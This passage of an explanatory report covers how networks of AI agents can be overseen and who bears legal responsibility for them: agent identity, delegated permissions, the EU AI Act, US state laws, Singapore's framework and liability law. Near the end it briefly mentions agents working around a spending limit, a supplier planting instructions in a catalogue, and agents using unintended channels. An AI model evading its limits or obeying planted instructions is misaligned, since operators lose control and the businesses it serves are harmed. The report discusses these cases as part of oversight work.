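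But a network might have no controller to watch. Lesser and Erman's three linked copies of Hearsay-II had none, and Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could also form without one.

The members of a decentralised network still make many local choices, and they need directories to find each other, somewhere to keep results, and a way to pay. Overseers can monitor all of these without finding a central controller. Fully decentralised systems also seem to be uncommon so far. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a review of software for building agents, reports that most frameworks meant for production still use developer-defined structures.

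The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because sensible local choices can together produce a bad result. Suppose the purchasing agents at fifty factories read that bearings may soon be scarce, and each orders twice as many as usual. Every order is within budget and comes from an authorised agent, but the orders together can cause the shortage. To detect this, someone has to watch total orders across the market, as Tomašev and colleagues propose.

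### Identity, permissions and logs

Overseers can't monitor connected agents unless they know which agent did what, and at present they often don't. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, reports that people commonly let agents use their accounts. The records then attribute the agent's actions to the person, so an investigator can't tell whether a factory's manager or the agent placed an order. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it, and permissions that expire soon and cover only the task.

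Much of the technology for this already exists. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that MCP relies mainly on OAuth, an older standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. With suitable payment software, the factory's manager could allow the purchasing agent to spend $5,000 with approved suppliers until Friday. A freight agent that it hired should receive less authority, perhaps $400 for one delivery. NIST says that standards for reducing permissions as they pass from agent to agent are still under development. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has proposed a framework for delegating authority to agents while keeping a clear record of who is accountable.

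Choosing the permissions is harder. Security engineers normally give a program the least access it needs, but an agent is useful partly because nobody has to plan its steps in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply this principle to an agent whose actions are unpredictable, but do not answer the question. They also ask what should happen when an agent combines pieces of information that are harmless separately but sensitive together.

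Their project focuses on agents inside businesses and, at least at first, excludes external agents from untrusted sources. So it should help control the purchasing agent's access to the factory's own records, but it may not cover an unfamiliar freight agent found in a search. Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an official, said the US government has no unified way to identify AI agents across its agencies.

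The protocols leave many other decisions to whoever deploys the agent. The factory has to choose which tools to trust, how much the agent may spend and which actions need approval. An investigator can use A2A's task identifiers to help connect two companies' records. If the factory also wants to know how the freight agent chose a carrier, it will need a contract requiring the freight company to keep and share that information.

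### Who the law holds responsible

Three companies share responsibility for the factory's agent: the model's developer, the software company that assembled the product, and the factory that uses it. Laws and official guidance divide their duties differently.

The EU AI Act has rules for the model's developer, the software company that sells the agent, and the factory that uses it to buy machine parts. The developer must give the software company documentation about the model's abilities and limits. The software company counts as the provider of the finished system because it sells it under its own name, and the factory counts as the deployer. Their duties depend largely on how the factory uses the agent. The Act lists selecting job applicants as a high-risk use, but not buying machine parts. If the factory repurposed the agent to choose temporary workers, it could become the provider of a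 high-risk system and take on duties such as risk management and record-keeping.

Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the companies that supply their tools and components, except for most free and open-source ones. This is reasonable for a catalogue of tools that the provider chose months earlier, but it is less clear how it would work for an agent that the product finds while running and uses for a few minutes.

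The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to individual general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If twenty cooperating models each took 10²⁴ calculations to train, their combined total would be twice the threshold, but no single model would reach it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider the tools the model can use, but the designation would apply to that model and not to the network.

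California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The software company in the example would not be covered just for connecting somebody else's model to a payment tool. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

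New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. The audits might examine how a developer tests its model with tools, but they are unlikely to cover the particular tools one factory has connected.

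Singapore focuses more on the organisation that uses the agent. Its framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, applies to any organisation that deploys agents there, including agents it got from someone else. It advises organisations to limit risks in advance, make particular people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The government updated the framework in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. For the factory, the framework is more directly useful than the American state laws.

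US federal guidance is voluntary too. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards and research on agents' identities. In October, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents but may also apply to deployers. Its definition of an agent system can include several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them, so an assembled team can count as one system.

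The document defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's limits or oversight. If the purchasing and inspection agents worked around a spending limit, that could qualify if they did it on their own, but not if they were following an instruction that a supplier had planted in a catalogue, because the document counts an attacker's instruction as an instruction. It also advises operators to restrict agents to intended communication channels, which might have prevented the message-board episode at OpenAI.

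Liability for ordinary mistakes is often simpler than these rules suggest. Suppose the agent orders 10,000 bearings when the factory needs 1,000. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The factory would therefore probably have to pay, unless the seller had reason to notice the mistake. It could then try to recover the money from the software company. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

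Responsibility is harder to assign when harm has several causes. For example, the inspection agent might miss a crack and the purchasing agent might ignore a warning about the supplier, and the part later breaks and injures a worker. Tomašev and colleagues suggest learning from corporate law, which can hold a company liable as a single entity without blaming a particular employee. But unlike a company, a group of agents that came together for one order has no registered address or assets. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that existing methods of mapping legal causes treat each link as either a responsible person or a passive object, and an agent that chooses its own steps doesn't fit well into either category. It proposes a graph that traces how people's commands and agents' decisions combined to cause the harm.

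The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold the maker of a defective component liable along with the maker of the whole product. It would help the injured worker more than the factory, because it compensates only individuals. To show which component was at fault, the worker might need records from the factory, the software company and the inspection company. A court can order them to disclose relevant evidence, but only if they kept it.
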